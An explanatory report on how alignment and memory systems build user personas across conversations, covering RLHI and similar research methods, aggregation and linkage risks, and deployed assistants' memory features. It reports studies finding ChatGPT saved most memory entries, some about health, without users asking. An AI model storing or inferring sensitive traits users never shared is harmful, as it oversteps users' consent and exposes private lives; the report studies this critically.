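# Privacy norms for alignment methods that profile users across many conversations

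## What does it mean to profile a user across many conversations?

Profiling a user across conversations means using many of a person's separate chats with an AI assistant to build a single description of that person. Developers do this mostly to tailor the assistant's answers to them. The description can be as mild as "likes short answers", but it can also include things the person never told the assistant.

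Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text until they can continue almost any text plausibly. The company running the service often keeps a record of each exchange between a user and the model, called a conversation log. Sampson and Bogen (2025) point out in *It’s (Getting) Personal* that companies may keep logs for further training or debugging even when they don't use them to personalise answers, so a chat that the assistant seems to forget may still be in a log.

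### Training on an average

A model that has only learned to continue text is not yet a good assistant. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the problem of making AI systems act consistently with human intentions, preferences and norms. Here we use the term more narrowly to mean training a model to respond as people want.

Nobody can write down in full what a good answer looks like, but people recognise one fairly easily, and the standard method relies on that. Developers show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer *y* a single score *r(y)*. The most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

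P(a random person prefers *y* to *y′*) = σ(*r(y)* − *r(y′)*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 points should win about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

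Everyone shares a single score, though, so the formula treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developers have complete data and the scores can take any value, answers end up ranked by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. This ranking is the Borda count, an old voting rule that tends to favour answers that few people mind over answers that many people love.

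Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. If those are the only two styles, training favours directness, and the assistant suits the 40% badly. Adding a lightly hedged answer can change the result. Suppose the 60% rank it second, behind the direct answer, while the 40% rank it first and the direct answer last. The direct answer wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival. The lightly hedged answer wins 40% against the direct one and 100% against the heavily caveated one, an average of 70%. It gets the highest score, although most people prefer the direct answer.

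People differ considerably in their values, and this affects which answers they prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers picked answers that would bring out differences in values, for example religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models clustered in a small part of that range and matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. Because of how the answers were picked, the 41% figure doesn't show how much people disagree about length or layout.

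The evidence on individual taste is shakier. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and compared each user's ranking of the models with the overall ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the same votes produced an average match of 0.43 under one rating formula (Elo, from chess) and 0.04 under another (Bradley–Terry). Some users had cast as few as 25 votes across a pool of 20 models, and rankings based on so few votes are noisy, which in itself pushes the match towards zero. The result fits the claim that people differ, but it is poor evidence that they have almost nothing in common.

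Gârbacea's remedy is for models to learn each person's preferences, within safety limits that apply to everyone. Developers can ask users for their preferences, and some assistants have a box where users can describe how they want to be answered. Otherwise, developers have to infer those preferences from what users have already typed.

### Persona, memory and inference

A persona is a short description of a user, inferred from past conversations and used to steer a model's training or its replies. In persona inference, a model reads many conversations by one user and writes the persona. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a research project at Meta, does this by giving a model the user's past messages and asking for up to five key points on how that user likes the assistant to respond. In its sample of 5,000 users from WildChat, a collection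 of over a million ChatGPT conversations, about 50% appeared to want expansive answers and 36% concise ones; about 60% appeared to want expert-level answers and 24% answers a beginner could follow. A model inferred these preferences from what people typed, and nobody asked the users about them directly.

A persona differs from what most assistants call memory. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, who showed ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories, describe two steps:

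- **Memory** comes from the first step, which extracts facts the user stated. An assistant stores those facts, or summaries of them, and brings them into later conversations.
- **Inference** is the second step, which derives things the user never stated, by combining those facts with general knowledge of the world.

One paper gives the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her position at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three. In a fuller version, she mentions waking up with a fever again and offers to send a client some work that night. The paper's software then infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while sick, and also guesses that she has an ongoing health problem.

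The usual term for inferring a personal trait, such as age, health or religion, is attribute inference. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model.) It can be hard to separate what a user said from what was inferred. For example, "takes time off for medical appointments" is partly something a user said and partly a pattern that somebody noticed.

### Five harmless chats

Take an invented user, Dana. Over two months she opens five chats with the same assistant, each for one small job.

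| What Dana asks for | What the chat suggests alone | What it suggests beside the others |
|---|---|---|
| A polite note to her manager, asking for Thursday off sick "again" | An employee is unwell | With the pharmacy costs in the budget, an illness that keeps coming back |
| Help with a visa form: what does "sponsoring employer" mean? | Someone, perhaps a friend, is renewing a work visa | Her right to stay may depend on the company whose manager gets the sick notes |
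| Recipes for a fasting month: filling meals to eat before dawn | Someone is cooking for Ramadan, possibly for guests | A likely religion and, with the visa, a guess at where she comes from |
| A household budget with rent, pharmacy costs and a monthly transfer to her parents | Money is a little tight | She has not much to live on if the job ends |
| A coding question about an error in a parcel-tracking script | Someone writes software, or is learning to | An occupation and, from a product name in the code, probably an employer |

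Together, the five chats suggest that Dana is a Muslim software developer with a recurring illness, few savings and a visa that depends on an employer whose name is easy to guess. She never wrote that description herself, and some of it may be wrong, since the visa could be her flatmate's and the recipes could be for her in-laws. Reading the chats together makes those explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

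The same chats would also support a much less revealing persona: the user wants short, formal drafts and likes official terms explained in plain words. Which persona the model writes depends largely on what the developer asks for, but in either case the model has read the sick note and the budget.

The information in the table's last column is available only once somebody knows that all five chats are Dana's. Establishing that separate conversations come from the same person is called linkage. If Dana signs in, her account links the chats automatically, but linkage does not require a name. Draft guidelines on anonymisation from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describe an advertising company that receives only a code derived from each visitor's device. The company uses that code to follow people across websites, profile them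 and choose their adverts. The EDPB still treats those people as identifiable because the company can tell them apart and treat them differently.

Aggregation means combining pieces of information that reveal more together than each does alone. In the standard account, which Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* reproduces, the legal scholar Daniel Solove wrote in 2006 that in combination "bits and pieces of data begin to form a portrait of a person". Combining information can also single somebody out. In another of the EDPB's examples, a street is full of people in black suits and people walking dogs, but only one person in a suit has a dog. Similarly, many people write software, many hold work visas and many fast, but far fewer do all three at one parcel-tracking company.

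Linking a user's conversations and inferring things about the user can occur separately. A company can link Dana's chats without concluding anything from them, and a model can guess at her health from the sick note alone. *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, similarly tests anonymised data separately for whether someone can link a person's records and whether someone can infer information about that person. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, likewise lists deducing traits from innocuous input and gathering scattered facts as different kinds of incident.

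Combining details from separate chats can reveal a secret that no single chat contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 288 invented chat histories. In its opening example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory entry in a third session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user is going to counselling. The researchers ran such histories through six memory systems, then had a small language model do an ordinary task, with an instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. Depending on the memory system, the model stated the complete secret (who, which service, where and when) in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. It did so in 22.9% of cases when given the full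 history, and in none when given no history.

The researchers built every case to make the clues fit together, so these rates do not measure how often real users run into the problem. The reason it is hard to catch is more likely to apply to real use. When the assistant stores the appointment date, nobody can know that the code and the directory entry will follow, so checking each chat for sensitive statements will miss the problem. Yang and colleagues also found that removing only the shared identifiers and other clues that connected the sessions, while leaving every sensitive detail visible, could change whether the model stated the secret. The links between records therefore matter as well as their contents.

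As profiling becomes more useful to users, it also tends to expose more about them. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) reports that, in simulations where a language model played the user, an assistant that consulted its memory gave better replies than one that didn't, but one could also infer more about the user from its conversations. Both differences grew as the sessions went on.

### Where a persona is used

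Jin and colleagues use personas in three places, and the difference matters for whoever the persona describes.

In **training**, the reward model uses the persona to score candidate answers, so the answer that suits that user scores highest. Training then makes the language model more likely to give such answers. If Dana's persona is used this way, it affects a model that other people will use too.

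When the persona is used for **replying**, the developer puts it before Dana's new message and instructs the model to tailor its answer where appropriate. The model itself does not change. Dana benefits directly, but someone has to store the persona for as long as she uses the service.

In **evaluation**, a judge, usually another language model, uses the persona to predict which of two answers the user it describes would prefer. This helps the developer compare models but does little for Dana. It may also involve another company. Jin and colleagues were training a Meta model, but their judge was OpenAI's o3, which generated its own summary of each test user from that user's earlier conversations.

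Dana mentioned Thursday so that a note to her manager would sound polite, and she listed her pharmacy costs so that a budget would add up. The persona uses these details for a different purpose. Under contextual integrity, an influential theory, privacy means that information flows as the norms of its setting require. Whether the persona respects Dana's privacy therefore depends largely on the norms of talking to a chatbot, including whether asking for help five times also means agreeing to let someone work out who she is.

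## How is a persona inferred and used to train a model?

Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which Jin and colleagues published in September 2025, is a useful example because they describe nearly every step of the method. They also ran similar training with and without personas, so their results give some idea of how much difference a persona makes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on conversations from WildChat.

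### Working out who is who

The first step is to group WildChat's conversations by person. Jin and colleagues write that they "restructure the dataset by user", but they don't explain in the paper or its appendices how they decided which conversations came from the same person.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a free chatbot that people could use without an account if they consented to the collection of their chats. The team estimated the number of users from IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Before releasing the data, they replaced each address with a scrambled code that stays the same whenever that address appears. They warned that researchers might be able to combine these codes with details of each visitor's browser and language to link one person's conversations. They didn't provide those links.

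Jin and colleagues probably relied on those codes, since the data contain little else they could use. If so, some of their personas may describe a household or an office that shares one connection, and some people may have several personas. Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed even mid-conversation. Training can work despite this noise, but somebody may have linked the users' chats afterwards, even though they had never created an account.

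Jin and colleagues then dropped conversations that were not in English or ran to more than ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply). They also dropped users with fewer than three conversations, too few to infer a persona from, and users with more than 100, who are often automated programs. Finally, they used a language model to select the users who gave meaningful feedback. One version of the method trained on data from 1,268 people.

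### Writing the persona

A language model uses everything a user typed in the remaining conversations to write the persona, a short list of response preferences.

The prompt limits the model's output to those preferences but doesn't limit what the model reads. Opening requests in WildChat average 725 characters, enough for a short letter or a fair amount about someone's circumstances. In Dana's case, the model would read the sick note, the visa form, the fasting recipes and the budget to write "prefers short, formal drafts". Zhao and colleagues had used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, but a sentence about a recurring illness may contain none of these.

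Jin and colleagues describe no check on whether a persona has captured anything besides preferences, and preferences can overlap with other information about a user. The unusual personas they found include users who repeatedly role-play with recurring characters, which is a preference about responses but could also be fairly personal. They mention "privacy-preserving personalization" only in a list of directions for future work.

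### Turning a persona into training data

The training needs pairs of replies to the same message, one better and one worse. RLHI gets them in two ways.

The first relies on users' complaints. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 26.5% of the user messages in WildChat as renewed attempts at the same task with some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then objected, "i said 2000 + word". Llama uses such a message to revise the original reply, and the revision becomes the preferred reply in the pair. However, Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones written by Llama to avoid training on OpenAI's text. The complaint is therefore about a reply that is no longer in the data, and the substitute may not have the same fault. A filter partly addresses this by discarding any revision that scores worse than the reply it replaces.

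Many requests have no useful follow-up, so training on them relies more on the persona. Llama is given the conversation and the persona and generates 64 candidate replies. The reward model Athene-RM-8B, which is also given the persona, scores them all, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form the pair. If Dana's persona includes a preference for short, formal drafts, a long, chatty email should score near the bottom without anyone asking Dana to judge it.

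Both versions then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on such pairs directly. With the persona added, the quantity to minimise is:

L = −E [ log σ( β · ( log [π_θ(*y⁺* | *x*, *p*) / π_ref(*y⁺* | *x*, *p*)] − log [π_θ(*y⁻* | *x*, *p*) / π_ref(*y⁻* | *x*, *p*)] ) ) ]

(Jin and colleagues print it without the minus sign, which turns it into a quantity to maximise.)

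- E is the average over all users and all their training examples.
- *x* is the conversation so far, and *p* is the persona of the user who had it.
- *y⁺* is the better reply and *y⁻* the worse one.
- π_θ(*y* | *x*, *p*) is the probability that the model in training would write reply *y* after reading *x* and *p*. θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training changes.
- π_ref is the same probability according to a frozen copy of the original model.
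- β sets how strongly the formula holds the model to that copy. A smaller β lets it move further away.
- σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability.

At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0 and σ gives 50%. Training lowers L by making the better reply more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was at the start. With persona-based rewards, Jin and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the difference between the two logarithms has to reach 200 before σ gives 88%. The difference can get that large because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of several hundred word fragments, and small shifts in each add up in the logarithm.

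The persona appears in all four probabilities, so the model learns which reply suits a user who fits a given description. A different description could favour the other reply. In practice, the persona *p* is a passage of text at the top of the model's instructions, so the model trains on every persona in the dataset. Jin and colleagues did not test whether the finished model could repeat any of these personas.

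### How much does the persona add?

Jin and colleagues tested the result on 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each, holding back each user's last five. The trained models answered the messages in those five conversations, and OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with ChatGPT's original reply. The useful comparison is with a model given the same kind of training on the same requests, but with a reward model that had no information about the user.

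| Win rate (%) | Llama before training | Rewards that ignore the user | Rewards that use the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation: which reply fits the user's persona better | 38.2 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Instruction-following | 30.6 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| Overall: which reply the user would prefer | 32.5 | 47.9 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test with no users in it | 20.9 | 77.0 | 77.9 |

Training with personas raised Llama's overall win rate by 18.8 points, compared with 15.4 for training without them, so the personas account for 3.4 points of the gain. On personalisation, they account for 8.3 of the 22.8 points gained.

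The personalisation score probably overstates how well the method personalises replies. The judge writes a persona of each user with the same prompt that Jin and colleagues used for the training data, then decides which reply fits it. A model trained to fit such personas should score well whether or not they are accurate. The overall score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the judge also has the persona when assigning it.

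Chance could also explain some of the 3.4 points. Jin and colleagues give no margins of error. Five conversations from each of 100 users, at WildChat's average of about 2.5 turns, would give about 1,300 replies. Each score would then have a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, although the margin for the difference between two models may be smaller because both answer the same messages.

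The 0.9-point difference on AlpacaEval, after correcting for judges' tendency to favour long answers, suggests that training on personas did not harm the model's general quality. Without the correction, the scores are 83.4 and 73.3, so the persona-trained model probably wrote longer replies. The two models were level on Arena-Hard, a second general test.

Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 50 turns each. The judges preferred the persona-trained model to untrained Llama 74% of the time. But the researchers report no human comparison with the model that ignored the user, so this result can't show what the persona contributed.

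Giving the model a persona when it replies is a separate step from training, and it had little effect by itself. Untrained Llama's personalisation score rose from 38.2 to 39.8, but its overall score fell from 32.5 to 31.3. The model trained on rewrites scored 54.9 overall with a persona, the best result in the study, and 52.0 without one. A stored persona seems to help mainly when a model has learned to use one, at least for a model this small.

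Much of the benefit comes from the feedback itself. Training on replies rewritten using the user's complaint gave an overall score of 52.0, compared with 46.3 for training on replies that Llama wrote again from scratch. In a separate mathematics experiment without personas, where simulated users only pointed out the wrong step, average accuracy on four reasoning tests still rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

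*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't use a persona. The method shows a model the user's next message and measures how that changes the probability of each word in the earlier reply. Training then discourages the words that became less likely. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five of the paper's measures, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval. The gains are modest, but the method doesn't require linking conversations from the same person.

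The persona probably adds something in RLHI, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on it. Anyone who defends profiling because it makes assistants better should count the 3.4 points rather than the 18.8.

### Personas that keep changing

RLHI generates a persona from a finished log. A deployed assistant's log keeps growing, and other researchers have built systems to handle that.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, created 1,000 simulated users whose preferences mostly come out in passing. Someone asks for help polishing an email, for example, and the email mentions what they like to eat. The system cuts a user's history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) and reads them in order. After each chunk, the model rewrites a single memory of at most 2,048 tokens:

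*M_i* = *f*(*C_i*, *M_{i−1}*)

Here *C_i* is the new chunk, *M_{i−1}* is the old memory and *f* is the language model. When the user asks a question, the model receives only the question and the latest memory. Jiang and colleagues call this text a memory, but it is close to a persona because it contains inferences as well as stated facts. Training rewards the model when its final answer suits the user, so the model has to predict which details will be useful later.

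On questions with four plausible answers, only one of which suited the user, this system chose correctly 55.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same small model scored 53.8% after similar training when it read the full history, and GPT-5-Chat, a leading model at the time, scored 45.6%. A short profile can therefore replace a long log without making the answers worse. The profile can still contain private information, because training rewards keeping any detail that might help later. Jiang and colleagues' example memory includes a mild seasonal pollen allergy as well as cooking, photography and walks by the river.

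The untrained models in the tests also made worrying mistakes. They were right 48.9% of the time about preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user, but only 33.0% of the time about preferences that went against one. When they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's own, accuracy fell to 17.5%. If the visa form in Dana's log belongs to her flatmate, a model may well attribute it to Dana.

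*Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) proposes IRIS, a method that revises a user's persona when it proves wrong. A model takes notes on recent interactions, including signs of dissatisfaction such as a rephrased question or an abandoned session, and turns them into a persona, a paragraph describing the user. It then predicts what the user will do next. If the prediction is far enough off, the model changes the parts of the persona that seem responsible. Another check compares the old and new versions and reduces any change that is too large, so that a short period of unusual behavior doesn't rewrite the whole description. Every 20 interactions, the model writes the persona again from its notes.

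Wu tested whether such personas, inferred from unrelated things 100 Reddit users had written, could predict how those users had judged other people's disputes. IRIS was right 61% of the time and a model with no persona 58%, where guessing would give 50%. That difference of three people in a single run is too small to show that the persona helped. An earlier trial used passages from six autobiographies, and the model had to pick which of two statements an author had made. Showing the model the author's recent text worked better than IRIS, at first by 25 percentage points.

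Wu addressed that weakness by adding the user's two most recent messages, word for word, to the end of the persona. This narrowed the gap to 94% against 81%, but it is hard to reconcile with Wu's privacy advice to keep only the persona and not the raw logs. If Dana's last two messages were her budget and her sick note, her persona would now contain both in full. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs (2025)* similarly combines a written persona with a selection of the user's earlier interactions.

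### Users as lists of numbers

A profile doesn't have to be text. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe each user with a short list of numbers, or vector. Their reward model gives every reply several scores instead of one, and each user has a set of weights that says how much each score counts:

*r_u*(*x*, *y*) = *w_u* · *R*(*x*, *y*)

*R* is the list of scores, which is the same for everybody, and *w_u* is the list of weights for user *u*, which add up to 1. Suppose one score tracks brevity and the other tracks formality, and Dana's weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A reply that scores 2 and 1 gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and a reply that scores 0 and 3 gets 0.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Dana should prefer the first reply about 69% of the time. In the real system, the scores are learned in training and have no names.

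For a new user, the system only has to estimate the weights, and it can start from a handful of choices between pairs of replies, without the user's personal history. But people who use a chatbot to get something done seldom provide those choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization (2026)* also starts from a small set of choices, and records how uncertain its estimate of the user is.

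*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a system that learns from users' follow-up messages instead of explicit choices. Words such as "redo" count against the last reply, and "thanks" counts in its favour. VARS keeps two vectors of 256 numbers for each user, one for lasting preferences and one that starts afresh each session. These vectors help select which of the user's stored "memory cards" the assistant should look at. Each card holds a written preference and the original messages it came from. The small model that writes the cards tends to extract too much. In testing, it caught 97.5% of real preferences, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct.

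With 60 simulated users, VARS completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 52.0% for the same system without the vectors and 54.3% for a model with no memory of the user. The clearer benefit was that the simulated users typed about 17% less with VARS than with the memoryless model.

*CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two forms. It summarises each user under several headings, such as tone or values, adds at most two quotations from the user's writing, and converts the result into a vector. When it knows too little about someone, it finds similar users and puts their summaries and quotations into the prompt. This raises a separate problem, because one person's words can then help shape the reply a stranger receives.

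| Design | What it reads | What it keeps about each user |
|---|---|---|
| RLHI (Jin and colleagues) | All the user's messages | Up to five response preferences, as text |
| PersonaMem-v2 (Jiang and colleagues) | The whole history, chunk by chunk | One text of up to 2,048 tokens |
| IRIS (Wu) | Recent interactions, including abandoned sessions | Notes, a paragraph and two messages word for word |
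| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Choices between pairs of replies | A short list of weights |
| VARS (Hao and colleagues) | Recent messages and follow-ups | Two vectors, plus cards with the original messages |
| CoPersona | Text the user has written | Summaries, quotations and vectors |

A vector still singles Dana out and predicts what she will like, though it looks more private than a paragraph because nobody can read it and learn that she is ill. Dana can't read it either, so she can't spot mistakes in it. Hao and colleagues recommend giving vectors the same access controls and deletion rules as the conversations themselves.

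Users can inspect and correct a persona written as text. Text also works in almost any model, so one company can pass a written persona to another, whose model can use it immediately. LoRe's weights, by contrast, can't be interpreted without the reward model that produced the scores. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a model to write summaries of users for a reward model to read. They report that replies written using these summaries beat those of standard GPT-4o by 72% to 28%. This effect is far larger than the one Jin and colleagues saw when they gave a persona to untrained Llama, perhaps because a stronger model makes better use of a persona.

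## What do deployed assistants record and infer about their users?

Commercial assistants now write profiles of their users, much as the research systems do. ChatGPT's profiles have changed the most, from a list of short notes to a description that a model keeps rewriting in the background.

### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself" (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). If a parent mentioned a toddler who loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later suggest a jellyfish for her birthday card. The model recorded such details during the conversation in notes called saved memories, which stayed on a list until the user deleted them. Quartz reported that the feature was on by default.

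OpenAI also promised to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless the user asked it to. It told Fortune (2024) that the memory feature would refuse to save passwords or passport numbers.

In April 2025, ChatGPT started drawing on past chats as well as its list of saved memories. Paying users got this feature first, and free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that covered only recent conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads many conversations and selects what to carry forward, without needing a cue such as "remember this".

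*ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched a more capable version of dreaming in June 2026. Dreaming had previously supplemented the saved notes, but the new version could replace them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. The profile also changes with time, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Paying users in the United States got this version first, with free users to follow within weeks.

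A profile like this is closer to a persona than the old list was, and it can affect small details of a reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT advises against food courts on the first night because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone.

According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, ChatGPT recalled relevant facts in 41.5% of tests with the 2024 system and 82.8% with the new one. Its score for respecting preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score on questions where the passage of time mattered rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses the information it has about a user, not whether it leaves out things the user would rather it had forgotten. A system could therefore improve on all three while becoming more intrusive.

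### What a user can see and change

By late October 2026, ChatGPT's memory could draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a reply. But the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

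Removing information from ChatGPT can take several steps. Suppose Dana finds a line about a work visa in ChatGPT's summary of her. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT should bring it up less, but the chat it came from remains. To remove the visa information, she has to delete it from the summary and any saved memory, then delete the chat and any file or connected app that contains it. Turning memory off doesn't delete her chats either, and if she turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from them.

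Even when memory is off, OpenAI reserves the right to use context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations". This exception also applies to temporary chats, which don't create memories.

ChatGPT may also add remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to web searches. If the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to train its models. For healthcare customers, OpenAI turns the new memory off by default in their workspaces and tells them not to enter patients' protected health information when using the feature.

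### Claude, Gemini and Meta AI

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's memory as a set of short files, one per topic, which users can read, edit or delete. Claude adds to them during conversations without needing to be asked. By default it doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, race, religion or politics. Users can let Claude save these, and a notice then appears each time it does. Claude won't save some information even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

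Under these rules, Claude should not save Dana's illness or religion unless she changes the setting, and it should never save her visa status. It could still save her job, her manager's name and perhaps her preference for eating before dawn. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, harmless details from separate chats revealed a secret when combined, which suggests that a rule applied topic by topic will miss some private information.

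Claude's current memory design makes it harder to delete information than the older version did. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the older version removed deleted conversations from its summary. In the new one, memories remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, so the user has to delete them separately.

Google's Gemini remembers past chats by default, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Users have to turn on the wider Personal Intelligence feature, which adds information from connected apps, including YouTube history. They can turn it off for a single chat, but it comes back on in the next one. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to view, edit and delete what a user has asked Gemini to remember.

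| Assistant | What its memory draws on | What the user can inspect | Default for personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats, saved memories, instructions, files, connected apps | A partial summary and some sources | On when OpenAI introduced it |
| Claude | Chats and tasks run in Anthropic's cloud | Every topic file | On, with sensitive topics off |
| Gemini | Chats, instructions, connected apps | Information the user asked it to save | On for past chats, off for connected apps |

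Meta announced in January 2025 that its assistant, Meta AI, would remember details from one-to-one chats on Messenger and WhatsApp. The company said users could delete these memories. Meta AI could also personalise answers using information Meta already held, such as the home location on a Facebook profile, even if the user had told the assistant little.

### What researchers found in real accounts

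Companies' descriptions don't show what an assistant actually saves. Two research teams examined what ChatGPT saves, using data that users downloaded from their accounts and donated.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT wrote its saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", and the users' downloaded files recorded each use of it. The files contained 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

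To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the message just before it for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one. They concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries without being asked.

This method misses requests such as "from now on, call me Ana", and it could mistake a question about a grocery store for a request to store something. The search terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requests may therefore be higher than 4%, but it would be large only if the method missed a great many of them.

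The researchers then had GPT-4o label the entries. It marked 28% as containing personal data under EU law and 7% as containing special category data, which gets extra legal protection. Among the participants, 54% had at least one entry with special category data, and 35% had at least one about their health.

Neither percentage is precise. On a sample of 100 entries, two of the researchers agreed 88% of the time, but the model agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. The 28% is probably too low under EU law, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. That would cover almost any note attached to someone's account, whereas GPT-4o seems to have looked for more obviously identifying details, such as names. The 7% could be too high or too low, since a modest number of false alarms would change such a small category a lot.

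Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise about sensitive information. Seven per cent of the 2,050 entries, or about 140, were sensitive, but the search found only 84 requests of any kind. If all 84 had concerned sensitive information, more than 50 sensitive entries would still have had no detected request behind them.

OpenAI's documentation has been inconsistent about whether ChatGPT saves memories only when users ask it to. In June 2026, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still defined saved memories as details that users had "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The October help page is more accurate, since it adds that ChatGPT can save useful context on its own. It also warns that "sensitive information can appear in Memory" if users share it, which leaves users more responsible for keeping such information out.

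Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of entries contained psychological information. The figure sounds worse than it is because this category includes wishes, goals and ordinary preferences. These "desires" appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, while emotions appeared in 14%, or about 7% of all entries. Some entries were still intimate. One recorded a fear of failure over career decisions, and another recorded that the user had felt lonely despite having friends and family.

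Most entries stayed fairly close to what people had typed. GPT-4o judged that 77% restated or summarised the user's words and 14% followed logically from them. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that it couldn't see. A typical small leap was from "Give me bands like Nirvana" to "User likes Nirvana". The old saved memories were therefore mostly records of what users had said, with some inference mixed in. (The researchers also built a tool that rewords questions so that they reveal less.)

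### Do passing symptoms become lasting traits?

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined health information in a larger group of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 7,051 memory entries from 766 of them. Like the earlier team, they searched the preceding message for signs of a request, but they included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They also counted near matches, with at least 80% similarity, to allow for typing errors and different spellings.

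By this measure, 95.36% of entries were unrequested. The researchers chose the 80% threshold after checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser threshold matched questions such as "do you remember the news?". Near matching helps catch misspelled requests but misses requests that are worded differently.

A third analysis shows how much the method matters. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* also studied ChatGPT histories donated by 766 people, apparently from the same collection. He had GPT-5 label the entries and found signs of a request in only 0.6% of them. Garimella did the analysis in a few hours and warns that the results need more checking.

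| Analysis | Entries | How it identified a request | Share without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 2,050 | Keywords | 96% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 7,051 | Keywords in several languages, with near matches | 95.4% |
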